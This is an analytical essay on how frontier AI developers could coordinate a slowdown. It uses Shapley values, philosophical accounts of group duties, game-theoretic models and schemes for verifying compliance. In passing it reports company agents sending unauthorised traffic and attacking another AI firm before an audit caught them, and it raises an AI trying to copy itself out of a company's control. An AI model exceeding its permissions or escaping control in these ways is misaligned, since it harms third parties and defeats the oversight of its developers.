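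For a six-month pause in deployment, the proposal gives two possible minimal coalitions: the heads of all the developers within six months of the frontier, or just the American president and the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party. If six companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of complying, the two political leaders would each need a chance of about 73 per cent to make full compliance equally likely. They might well be less likely to comply than that, and they would also have to make the companies obey. But there are only two of them to persuade, and they have powers that no company has.

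The proposal is to rank decision-makers by their Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each person adds to a coalition. To calculate it, we imagine the members joining one at a time, record how much each one raises the value of the best achievable plan, and average over every possible order. Suppose that a pause requires developer A and at least one of B and C. Of the six possible orders, A completes the coalition in four, and B and C complete it in one each. If a successful pause is worth 1, the Shapley value is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A campaigner should spend most of her time on A, because the pause could not happen without A. If the pause required all three, each would have a Shapley value of 1/3.

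Chinese developers may belong to the minimal coalition even though their models trail the best American ones, depending on how long they would take to catch up. Suppose a developer is *L* months behind and keeps working at the leaders' usual speed. If the leaders stop, it catches up after *L* months. If they slow to a fraction *s* of their usual speed, it catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. A company six months behind would take a year to catch up with leaders working at half speed. It could stay out of a shorter slowdown without overtaking them, but a two-year slowdown would have to include it.

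We cannot read *L* directly from a difference in benchmark scores. When the best score on an index rises by 15 points a year, a 5-point gap corresponds to four months, but only if the index measures the abilities the slowdown is about. Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released. A follower's speed may also change once the leaders slow down. It will fall if the follower was learning from their published work, or rise if the follower can hire their engineers and win their customers.

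This arithmetic is why the proposal calls for somebody to study particular people in advance. Under the proposal, a laboratory seeking a pause would consult a memo titled "What would persuade Liang Wenfeng to agree to a 6 month pause". The memo would cover what Liang, who runs DeepSeek, has said about risk, whom he trusts, what incentives he faces and how he would respond to new evidence, such as an AI system trying to copy itself out of a company's control.

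DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, the numerical values a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and adapt the model, and nobody can recall the copies. A policy that restricts the use of a published model would therefore need everyone with a copy to cooperate, which is hopeless if there are thousands of them. A policy on the pace of training needs far fewer participants, because most people with a copy cannot afford to train a better model from it. DeepSeek would still have to take part if it were close enough to the frontier.

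### When can a group do something?

Identifying the necessary members does not establish that they can act as a group. Lawford-Smith argues that a group's abilities are built from its members' abilities to do the relevant parts. For example, a removal company can lift a piano because each worker can carry part of it, but the company can't do a triple somersault just because one worker can.

Lawford-Smith's hardest example is the German army under Hitler, which had weapons, training and better access to him than almost anybody else. She concludes that the army still lacked the ability to overthrow him, because the soldiers could not do their parts. A coup needs planning, and a soldier could not start planning without confiding in others. Informants were everywhere, so he would soon have confided in one, and the likely penalty for treason was death. She admits that this stretches the idea of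 inability, since danger alone does not normally make an action impossible for an individual, but she argues that the soldiers were prevented "for all practical purposes".

An executive who proposes a slowdown to her rivals may lose investors, or even her job, but she faces far less danger than a soldier does. Unless the law stops her from talking to her rivals, she would have trouble arguing that she cannot do her part.

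In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins attributes abilities to groups more generously. By her definition, an unorganised group can produce an outcome if each member can contribute to a pattern of behaviour across the group that would reliably produce it. The members don't need a shared plan or even to know that they are contributing. For example, shoppers standardise the price of milk, and humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable. By this definition, the German army may have been able to overthrow Hitler after all, since he could hardly have survived if every soldier had turned on him at once.

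Collins also thinks that everyone on Earth is able to touch their nose next Tuesday, which Stemplowska denies. Collins says that if aliens told us all to do it or face destruction, nobody would question our ability. But the aliens would be telling people what to do as well as giving them a reason to do it, which Stemplowska's account does not allow. Collins has a different aim, to stop people from claiming to be unable when they are only unwilling.

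Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, objects that Collins's definition allows luck to count as ability. If 500 unskilled darts players each have a 1 per cent chance of hitting the bull's eye, the chance that at least one hits it is over 99 per cent, so the group reliably produces a hit. But Albertzart denies that the group has the ability to hit the bull's eye, since the hit results only from the number of throws. Similarly, if chip shortages happened to delay every developer's next model, the industry would slow down without exercising any ability to do so.

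Albertzart reserves the term "joint ability" for cases where agents can intentionally perform an action together. This normally requires a shared goal or plan and some awareness of what the others intend, so it differs from Stemplowska's sense of "joint". Each individual has such an ability, but only in relation to the others. Hanno may be able to dance a pas de deux with partners of a certain height and skill, but not with Jane if she has broken her leg or refuses to dance.

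Albertzart separates the ability to do something together from the question of who is necessary. Two men may be able to carry a table together even if one of them could carry it alone. Sharing the work can also be fairer. A developer with a long enough lead might be able to secure a short delay by itself, but that would not show that it ought to bear the whole burden.

Collins and Albertzart would probably disagree about whether developers can slow down now. Collins's definition implies that they can, because each company can postpone its own training runs and the industry would reliably slow down if all of them did. On Albertzart's view, a developer can slow down with its rivals only if those rivals are willing. Collins's verdict is more useful for judging the companies' claim that events are beyond their control. Albertzart's account is more useful to an executive planning for next month,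 who needs to know whether rivals will join her.

### Who is to blame if nobody acts?

If the right members exist and could act, but each does nothing because it correctly expects the others to do nothing, it is hard to say who has done wrong. Stemplowska discusses Estlund's example of two surgeons, Slice and Patch. A patient will die, though not painfully, unless Slice cuts and Patch stitches. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Each surgeon is going golfing whether or not the other attends to the patient. Slice ought not to cut, because Patch won't be there to stitch, and Patch has no reason to turn up if Slice hasn't cut, so the patient dies needlessly.

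Estlund finds three plausible beliefs about the case that cannot all be true:

1. Something morally wrong happens when the surgeons leave the patient to die.
2. If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
3. No agent in this case had an obligation to act differently.

The puzzle would not arise with a single surgeon. Estlund (2017), in *Prime Justice*, discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it but will not write it even if he accepts. Perhaps he ought to decline, given that he won't write it, but he still has a duty to accept and write it, because he could do both. A developer that refuses to join a slowdown because it expects to break its own promise later is in the same position, and its weakness does not excuse it. The surgeons' case is different because Slice cannot do Patch's stitching for him. Estlund calls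 the difficulty of saying who has the duty in such cases the "puzzle of plural obligation" and leaves it unsolved.

Stemplowska gives up the first belief. She assumes that the surgeons cannot communicate and that each has good reason to expect the other to be absent. Neither can then know that his part is needed, so operating is not feasible for them, and failing to operate is not a moral failure. We can still criticise them if they are glad the patient dies, or do not regret it. If Slice had reason to think Patch would come, or had a way to bring him, it would be wrong for Slice to go golfing.

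Lawford-Smith, by contrast, blames the removal company but none of its members if nobody lifts the piano because each man reasonably believes that the others will run away. Each man owed his share only in the absence of that belief, so none has failed in his duty. The company is to blame because it was able to lift the piano and ought to have done so. *The feasibility of collectives' actions* (Lawford-Smith 2012) also defends the conclusion that a group can be blameworthy when no member is.

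On Lawford-Smith's account, a group's duty can remain unfulfilled even when every member has discharged his share. This may seem wrong, since the shares should add up to the whole duty, as eight slices make up a cake. Lawford-Smith replies that we could guarantee this only by making the shares unconditional. Kewa would then have to stay and push uselessly at the piano after the others had fled, when he could be looking for help.

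Stemplowska and Estlund assume that a group can fail morally only if some member does. Lawford-Smith denies this, but her verdict relies on the company being an organised group with a duty of its own. If Slice and Patch ran a medical practice together, she could blame the practice, and so reject the third belief. If they are just two surgeons in the same town, she may have nobody to blame either. In a later article, from 2015, which Albertzart quotes, she says that unorganised groups have no duties because "there is nothing that they could do".

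Rival developers are more like two surgeons in the same town than like a removal company. So, on Lawford-Smith's view, "the industry" cannot be blamed for racing, at least until it has some way of deciding as a group. Stemplowska's verdict that the surgeons are innocent does not clear the individual companies, because it depends on the surgeons being unable to communicate, and chief executives can ask one another what they would do.

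Talking might only confirm each company's fears. Slice could telephone Patch and learn that he is going golfing. Slice's excuse depends on Patch being away, but in Estlund's description each surgeon would go golfing even if the other stayed. That detail seems to matter here, because a developer that says its rivals will not stop has not yet said whether it would stop if they did.

### The duty to organise

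Collins offers a way to assign duties even where no organised group exists. She argues that a large unorganised group cannot have obligations, despite its abilities, because obligations are meant to guide choices and such a group cannot make decisions. If a loudspeaker told humanity to halt climate change, no individual could simply decide to do so, and humanity has no procedure for making decisions.

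Collins considers whether a set of conditional promises could amount to a group decision. Suppose a driver decides to turn left if the car in front does. Both drivers' decisions help cause the second car's turn, but it would be strange to say they had made one decision, particularly if the driver in front didn't know about the other's plan. Even when people exchange their promises openly, Collins thinks each still makes her own decision. By this reasoning, six developers that each announced "we will slow down if you do" would not yet be a group that could decide how long to slow down or what to do about a defector.

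Collins restricts her argument to large groups and leaves open whether small ones can share an obligation without being organised. Six companies are few enough for that question to apply. She notes that Schwenkenbecher, a philosopher who defends shared obligations, relies on examples that are simple to understand and to cooperate in. A slowdown in AI development is not simple in either way, so the small number of companies may not do much to support a shared obligation.

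Gendreau (2020) explains that Collins, in her book *Group Duties*, divides groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. Only a collective has both shared goals and a shared procedure for making decisions. Developers that all say they favour a slower pace may share a goal, but they are not a collective until they also have such a procedure.

Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* that when only a collective could do what is needed and none exists, individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming one. The new collective then acquires the duty to act. *Beyond Individualism*, also by Collins, adds that individuals have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately. Albertzart's account allows for something similar, since people who cannot yet act together may be able to create an organisation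 that can.

A developer could therefore be right that its rivals will not stop, and be excused from stopping alone, but still have a duty to help organise them. It would first have to ask them what they would do, or find other good evidence of it. It would then have to state its terms in enough detail for them to accept. For example, it could offer to postpone its next large training run for six months if four named companies did the same, and to let an agreed outsider decide whether they had. If the companies could not set up a body to do this themselves, it could ask a government to create one, much as Kewa ought to find more people to lift the piano.

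The developer can make an offer even if its rivals refuse to reply, so it can't excuse itself from this duty as easily as from the slowdown. Further offers might be pointless after repeated refusals, and competition law may limit what the companies can discuss. But a company that had opposed every proposal for a common body would find it hard to claim that it had tried.

A company could also make an offer it knows nobody will accept. If it promises to slow down only when every developer in the world does, it will probably never have to. Its offer is more credible if it requires only a minimal coalition to agree. A developer that insists on a further member should be able to explain how the slowdown would fail without that company, for instance by estimating how soon that company would catch up.

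## Testing whether developers gain by holding back

If its rivals slowed down, a developer might gladly do the same, or it might use the chance to pull ahead. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a 2021 review, distinguishes situations where individual and collective interests diverge from those where they converge, and adds that collective action is generally easier when they converge. Two simple games show the difference precisely.

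### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two developers each choose to slow down or to race. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to one developer, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. Its rival faces the same numbers.

In a prisoner's dilemma, they might be:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing brings a developer 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So each developer races whatever it expects its rival to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by slowing. Greater confidence that the rival will slow doesn't help, because even a developer that is certain of this gains by racing.

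Swapping the 3 and the 4 produces an assurance game, which economists also call a stag hunt:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Now each developer does best by matching its rival, so if both are slowing or both are racing, neither gains by changing course alone. Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better only if *p* is above 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to slow or race should therefore race, even though it would prefer both to slow.

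The requirement is much stricter with more rivals. Suppose there are five, and slowing brings a payoff of 4 only if all five slow. If their choices are independent, *p*⁵ must exceed 2/3, so each rival must slow with a probability above about 0.92. If the slowdown still works when one rival races, a probability of about 0.77 is enough. If one public signal leads all five to slow or race together, the required probability falls back to 2/3.

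The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of between 1 and 2 for racing would turn it into an assurance game, and with a fine above 2, slowing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. In an assurance game, good evidence that the rival will slow may be enough. A promise to slow is weak evidence even there, because a developer that intends to race also gains if its rival slows, getting 3 instead of 2, and so would make the promise whether or not it meant to keep it.

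### What repetition changes

Developers choose repeatedly whether to hold back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) seems to be the first systematic account of when AI companies would cooperate. It notes that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can resemble a stag hunt, because each player can reward restraint and punish a lack of it.

The first table shows how. Suppose the developers play it over and over, and each round matters 90 per cent as much as the one before. A developer can either race in every round or follow a conditional plan, which is to slow until its rival races and then race for good. Adding up the rounds gives:

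| | Rival follows the conditional plan | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the conditional plan | 30 | 18 |
| Always race | 22 | 20 |

This is an assurance game in which cooperation is fairly easy to achieve, because a developer does better by following the conditional plan if it thinks the chance that its rival will follow it too is above 20 per cent.

The result depends on developers giving enough weight to future rounds. If each round counted less than half as much as the one before, always racing would again be best whatever the rival did. Askell and her co-authors warn that very rapid AI progress could have this effect, since a developer that gained a decisive lead in one round would have little to fear from retaliation in the next.

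### Five factors that make restraint more likely

Askell and colleagues, who were then all at OpenAI, wrote about companies investing enough in safety, but their reasoning covers slowing down as well. Let *a* be the value of both slowing, *b* of slowing alone, *c* of racing alone and *d* of both racing. A developer should slow if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In an assurance game, this means *p* must exceed (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)). The paper derives five factors from this inequality, one for each quantity. With the numbers used above, raising *a* or *b* by one point, or lowering *c* or *d* by one point, reduces the confidence a developer needs from 67 to 50 per cent.

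| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer is more confident that others will hold back | *p* rises | 67% |
| Shared upside | Restraint by all is worth more | 4 becomes 5 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | 3 becomes 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Racing by all is worse | 2 becomes 1 | 50% |

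OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples from other industries. Electronics manufacturers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that didn't (low exposure). Makers of USB connectors gain almost nothing by departing from the standard, because their products would not fit most devices (low advantage).

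The factors affect one another. If a developer learns that its rival now has less to gain by racing alone, it has more reason to trust the rival, which may make the rival trust it in turn, and trust can also decline in the same way.

Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that real companies can hold back to different degrees, cut corners without meaning to, and may disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement. They also assume that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage. If later entrants do better, for instance by copying the leader's research, companies have less reason to race.

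### A model in which rivals can pause without an agreement

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate *g* that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk never falls as the gap between the firm's capability and the threshold widens.

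A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. When both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. When both keep to the safety threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), so each firm gives up (1 − *g*)(α − β) in growth. If one firm keeps to the threshold while its rival races, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits as much as before.

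Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the true, changing risk does. There are three possible results:

- If the effective hazard is below the cost of pacing together, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold.
- If it lies between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
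- If it is above the cost of pacing alone, pacing is an equilibrium and racing everywhere is not.

In one of their numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so pacing costs 0.5 if the rival also paces and 1 if it doesn't. The effective hazard is between the two, at 0.9. If the firms are tied at the threshold, pacing together is worth 0.40 times a firm's initial rate of profit, and racing together is worth about 0.34. But if the rival will always race, a firm with a small lead does slightly worse by slowing until the rival catches up than by racing at once. Each firm would rather pace, but only if its rival does too, which is the structure of an assurance game.

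In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. If the two are level and slightly above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, both race, because safety would take too long to catch up and their existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. So self-interested firms may be willing to pause early, when the danger is small, but not later, when it is large. A government that waits for an emergency before asking developers to pause could find that they no longer gain by agreeing.

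Faster safety research, a higher risk of disaster and more patient firms all favour pacing. But in the middle case, the model does not determine which equilibrium the firms will reach.

The encouraging result depends mainly on each firm seeing its rival's speed and responding at once, so a firm that breaks away gains almost no lead before the other starts racing too. The firms also agree on where the safety threshold is, whereas the employees who signed the July 2026 letter thought the tools for pacing did not yet exist. And there are only two firms, so neither has to wonder which of several rivals will break away first.

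### A model in which rivals race

Gan (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The players are three companies going through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of the three companies chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent and the rest goes to serving customers. Devoting more to capability ends the period sooner, which leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each company keeps a basic value and competes for a commercial prize, which it is more likely to win the earlier it finishes. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by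 about 2.5.

Gan then calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. By finishing a month sooner, a company gains 0.25 per cent from receiving its money earlier and about 2.5 per cent from better odds of winning the prize. A company that delays alone slows one of the three research programmes that create the danger, so it removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all three would lower the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, no company gains a lead and each counts the whole reduction from all three delaying, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

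The table shows the resulting risk of catastrophe. "Common rule" means that all three companies have the same research share, chosen to maximise their combined value.

| Arrangement | Safety share | Research share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 5% | 50% | 75.0% |
| All race, with more safety work required | 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| One slows to the common-rule share | 5% | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
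| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule | 5% | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with more safety work required | 25% | Not given | 4.1% |

The lowest figure, 4.1 per cent, requires both the common rule and the larger safety share. The common rule alone gives 5.8 per cent but lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed helps less than one might hope, because the companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to have this weakness, since it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

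None of these figures is a measurement. Gan takes the 75 per cent as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the competition for the prize so that they choose to spend that much. The model therefore estimates how much restraint would help if companies raced this hard, but it cannot be evidence that they would.

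Gan repeats the calculation assuming a 25 per cent risk under racing, which the common rule lowers to 3.8 per cent. Racing is still riskier, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The rule also maximises value only for the companies. It leaves out what customers would lose by waiting almost six years for better models, and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

One unexpected result is that the companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule, if each published every discovery immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all three programmes, so each would take the full danger into account. Gan notes that real publication is slower and less complete, and that publishing would also help foreign rivals.

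### Why the two models disagree

Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to keep to the common-rule share would fail, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can last without enforcement if the danger is great enough. The results differ mostly because of timing. In Gan's model, companies fix their research shares at the start, so one that breaks away keeps its lead to the end. In Fudenberg and Koh's, companies can respond to a rival's move within moments. The difference is much like that between playing the prisoner's dilemma once and playing it repeatedly.

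Gan says the results could change if, among other things, companies changed strategy or could see who was ahead. In the model, three level companies each have a one in three chance of winning the prize. A one-month lead raises a company's chance to about 35 per cent, and a one-year lead raises it to 55 per cent. If rivals could match any acceleration within a month, breaking away would therefore add very little to a company's chance of winning.

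A follower's behaviour after the leader slows down would help show which model fits. In both models, the follower keeps going at first. It then slows when it draws level in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, but carries on into the lead in Gan's model. Both models also allow for developers racing now, so neither the current race nor a follower's failure to stop immediately tells us which one fits.

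If a follower slowed after catching up with the leader, with no law requiring it to, that would be good evidence for Fudenberg and Koh. If it kept going without slowing, that would be weaker evidence for Gan, since the follower might just be in the racing equilibrium. A more direct test would be to measure how long developers take to change their research spending after a rival visibly speeds up or slows down. Companies use the same chips to serve customers and do research, so they could probably move chips from one to the other quickly. But a company can respond only to changes it knows about, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when rivals can hide their progress.

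### Is failure built into the structure?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that attempts to coordinate AI development face a structural trap, which he also finds in overgrazing, climate change and long working hours. He claims that coordination fails in this way if and only if five conditions hold:

1. Several independent parties make their own decisions.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
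3. Seeking an advantage pays more whatever the others do.
4. All would be better off if all held back.
5. Something prevents effective enforcement, such as the lack of an authority or of any way to check compliance.

The third condition, dominance, is the most important because if it holds, nobody holds back voluntarily. The proof takes only a few lines. Together, the conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with many players and no enforcement, so the main question is whether AI developers satisfy them.

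Dasdan argues that accelerating is the dominant strategy because a developer that accelerates may capture the whole market if its rivals hold back, and one that holds back becomes obsolete if its rivals accelerate. The second claim is plausible, but it also holds in an assurance game, where accelerating is the best response to rivals that accelerate. Only the first claim can show that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

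That part conflicts with Dasdan's later argument that even the likely winner would be better off if everybody held back. He argues that the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, so the expected value of winning is negative "even for the victor". But if that is true, a developer whose rivals are holding back does better to hold back too, and racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning safely is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth -20, and restraint by everyone is worth 4. Racing alone is then the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent, and winning has a negative expected value only if the chance is above 33 per cent, so no single estimate of the danger can support both claims.

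Dasdan could reply that developers act on what they believe, and that they may underestimate the danger. He concedes that his argument is weaker on this point, and says that developers who ignored the danger would still waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff. With this reply, racing remains the dominant strategy for developers who think the danger is small, but the trap then depends partly on their opinions, which evidence might change.

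Dasdan's treatment of bank runs raises a similar doubt. He says they meet all five conditions, but also that a depositor gains by withdrawing "if others might withdraw". A depositor who is sure that everyone else will stay has no reason to leave, so withdrawing is not a dominant strategy and a bank run is an assurance game. This fits with how deposit insurance works, which is largely by reassuring people. If Dasdan's test misclassifies bank runs as a prisoner's dilemma, it could misclassify AI in the same way.

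He also argues that repeated interaction cannot make coordination work, because that would require patient players, a game with no known end and perfect observation of what others do. The last requirement is too strong. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can survive some delay in observing a rival's progress, and a delay of any length if the danger is great enough.

Dasdan's evidence does not settle the matter either. He points out that Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, but they were trying to defeat each other in a war. He also notes that thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and no pause followed. That would also happen in an assurance game if every developer expected the others to carry on.

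To his credit, he says what would prove him wrong. One example is a voluntary, verifiable pause of at least 12 months by the major developers. Another is a verifiable global cap on computing power or capabilities that is enforced and that nobody breaks. A pause of a few weeks would not refute him, since he predicts that voluntary pauses will collapse quickly. His comparison with arms control also holds despite these objections. Chemical and nuclear weapons had mainly military value, while AI could also be profitable, so developers would have commercial reasons to race even if governments had no military ones.

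### Where the five factors stand in 2026

Outsiders cannot observe what developers expect to gain or lose, but there is some evidence about each of the five factors.

Developers have done more to build trust through statements than through actions a rival could check. Several chief executives endorsed pacing in September 2026, but this required little sacrifice. Developers still keep much of their most capable work private until they release it.

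How much developers would jointly gain by holding back depends on how much safety researchers could achieve with the extra time. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge stopped growing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. By the time Fudenberg and Koh wrote, 1,386 employees of frontier developers had signed the July letter on pacing, which suggests that many people close to the work think the time would be useful.

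Exposure has probably increased since 2019. Dasdan describes how OpenAI began as a non-profit, then capped its investors' returns, and finally became a public benefit corporation so that it could raise money without that cap. A company that relies on investors for enormous sums has more to lose by falling behind alone. Developers could reduce this exposure by promising to help whoever holds back. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2018, when it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did.

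It is harder to say whether racing alone now brings a smaller advantage. Dasdan reports that in early 2025 DeepSeek matched leading models on reasoning at a far lower training cost. If followers can catch up that cheaply, a lead is worth less. But Dasdan concludes that more companies now have a chance at the final prize, and so a reason to race for it. Which view is right depends on whether there is a final prize or only a series of temporary leads.

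Estimates of the shared risk of catastrophe vary widely. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates run from 5 to 10 per cent, though these do not assume a full-speed race. If developers disagree this much, they may not be playing the same game in the game-theoretic sense.

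Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms agree about the danger, but their example can be adapted to firms that disagree. Suppose one firm still puts the effective hazard at 0.9, while its rival puts it at 0.3. By the rival's estimate, racing together is worth 0.43 and pacing together only 0.40, so it races whatever the first firm does. The first firm would pace if its rival did, but because the rival races, it does better to race too. Both firms could pace if the rival were persuaded that the danger is greater. They could also do so if a penalty took slightly more than 8 per cent of what the rival expects to earn by racing, as long as the first firm could tell that the penalty was working.

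## Checking whether each developer can see what the others do

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model see each other's speed and respond at once. Real developers often learn what a rival has been doing only when it releases an AI model, months after the work was done. A developer that keeps to a slowdown therefore needs some way to check on the others, and a developer tempted to cheat will consider how long it could go undetected.

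### What somebody would have to observe

Some promises are much easier to check than others. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

| What the policy covers | Who could confirm it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety policy | Anyone who reads it | The company may not follow it |
| The size of a training run | Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing power, but only someone with its records can confirm a particular run | The company may split the run or do part of it elsewhere |
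| The result of a dangerous-capability test | An evaluator who has the model can repeat the test | The company may hand over a weaker version |
| The share of staff and computing power spent on capability research | Someone who can read internal records and question staff | Much research improves both safety and capability, so the company can choose the label |
| Algorithmic progress | Someone who can see unreleased models and experiments, and even then only roughly | The evidence is hard to interpret and commercially valuable |

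Anthropic announced two measures on 30 November 2026 that differ in how easily an evaluator could check them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. An evaluator could check this from records of what its chips were doing. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. To check that, an evaluator would have to know when the model was ready and whether any researcher had used it for that purpose before the 14 days were up, perhaps just by asking it for advice about an experiment.

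### Why progress inside a company is the hardest to see

Algorithmic progress, the discovery of more efficient methods, can come from a small experiment that needs no new chips and doesn't visibly change a data centre's electricity use. Perhaps only a few colleagues know the result, and the company has strong reason to keep it secret.

A developer's rate of progress is hard to measure, even with inside access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

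CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's models, and that it attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. So an inspector who measured only computing power could have missed it. An observer who looked only at released models could also have missed it, because, as the blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, those models alone are compatible with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

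Suppose developers had agreed not to exceed 1.5 times their earlier pace. METR's best estimate would have put Anthropic over the limit, but the range of uncertainty includes values below it. Anthropic could have disputed the finding in good faith, and a rival looking for an excuse to race could have treated it as proof of a violation.

### How long can a breach stay hidden?

Suppose two developers have agreed to hold back. Each gains 3 a month if both hold back, 5 if it races alone, and 1 if both race. As in the earlier repeated game, each month counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, and both race permanently once either discovers that the other is racing.

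Mutual restraint is again worth 30 in total. A developer that cheats and is discovered after *k* months gets 5 a month until then and 1 a month afterwards, which adds up to

50 − 40 × 0.9^*k*.

If discovery takes six months, cheating is worth 28.7, which is less than holding back is worth. If it takes seven, cheating is worth 30.9, which is more. A check that reliably finds a breach within six months therefore deters cheating.

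When AI progresses faster, developers can tolerate less delay, because a lead of a few months represents more progress and is worth more. In the next table, only the payoff from racing alone changes.

| Monthly payoff from racing alone | Gain over restraint | Longest delay that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6 months |
| 7 | 4 | 3 months |
| 9 | 6 | 2 months |
| 13 | 10 | 1 month |

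If progress becomes twice as fast and the gain from cheating also doubles, from 2 to 4, the tolerable delay in detecting cheating falls from six months to three. When the payoff exceeds 21, cheating is worthwhile even if the rival discovers it after one month.

Faster progress might also make mutual racing more dangerous, which would have the opposite effect. If the payoff from mutual racing fell from 1 to −1 while the payoff from racing alone rose from 5 to 7, a six-month delay would again be short enough. But this helps only if developers believe that mutual racing has become more dangerous.

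Discovery can come at a random time instead of on a fixed date. In the original example, a constant one-in-nine chance of being caught each month is enough to deter a cheat. Catching one would then take nine months on average, which is longer than the six-month limit. The chance still deters because a cheat might lose its gains in the first month or two, and early losses matter most. Unannounced inspections can therefore deter better than their average delay suggests.

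False alarms also reduce the value of mutual restraint. If there were a 5 per cent chance each month that somebody wrongly reported a breach and set off permanent racing, mutual restraint would be worth about 24 instead of 30. Developers could reduce this loss by agreeing to investigate, or to race for only a few months, before abandoning restraint permanently.

Delays in 2026 suggest that these limits could be hard to meet. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, after the agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That is a delay of about two months inside the company itself. METR took twelve weeks to study Anthropic and publish the result, which would be quick enough for the first two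 rows of the table but not for the others. The acceleration it measured had begun about a year earlier. However, METR was not checking compliance with a limit, and a permanent team with established methods should be faster.

### Measuring computing power

Computing power is more promising to measure because it depends on many physical chips. The computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that capacity used, and the run's length in seconds.

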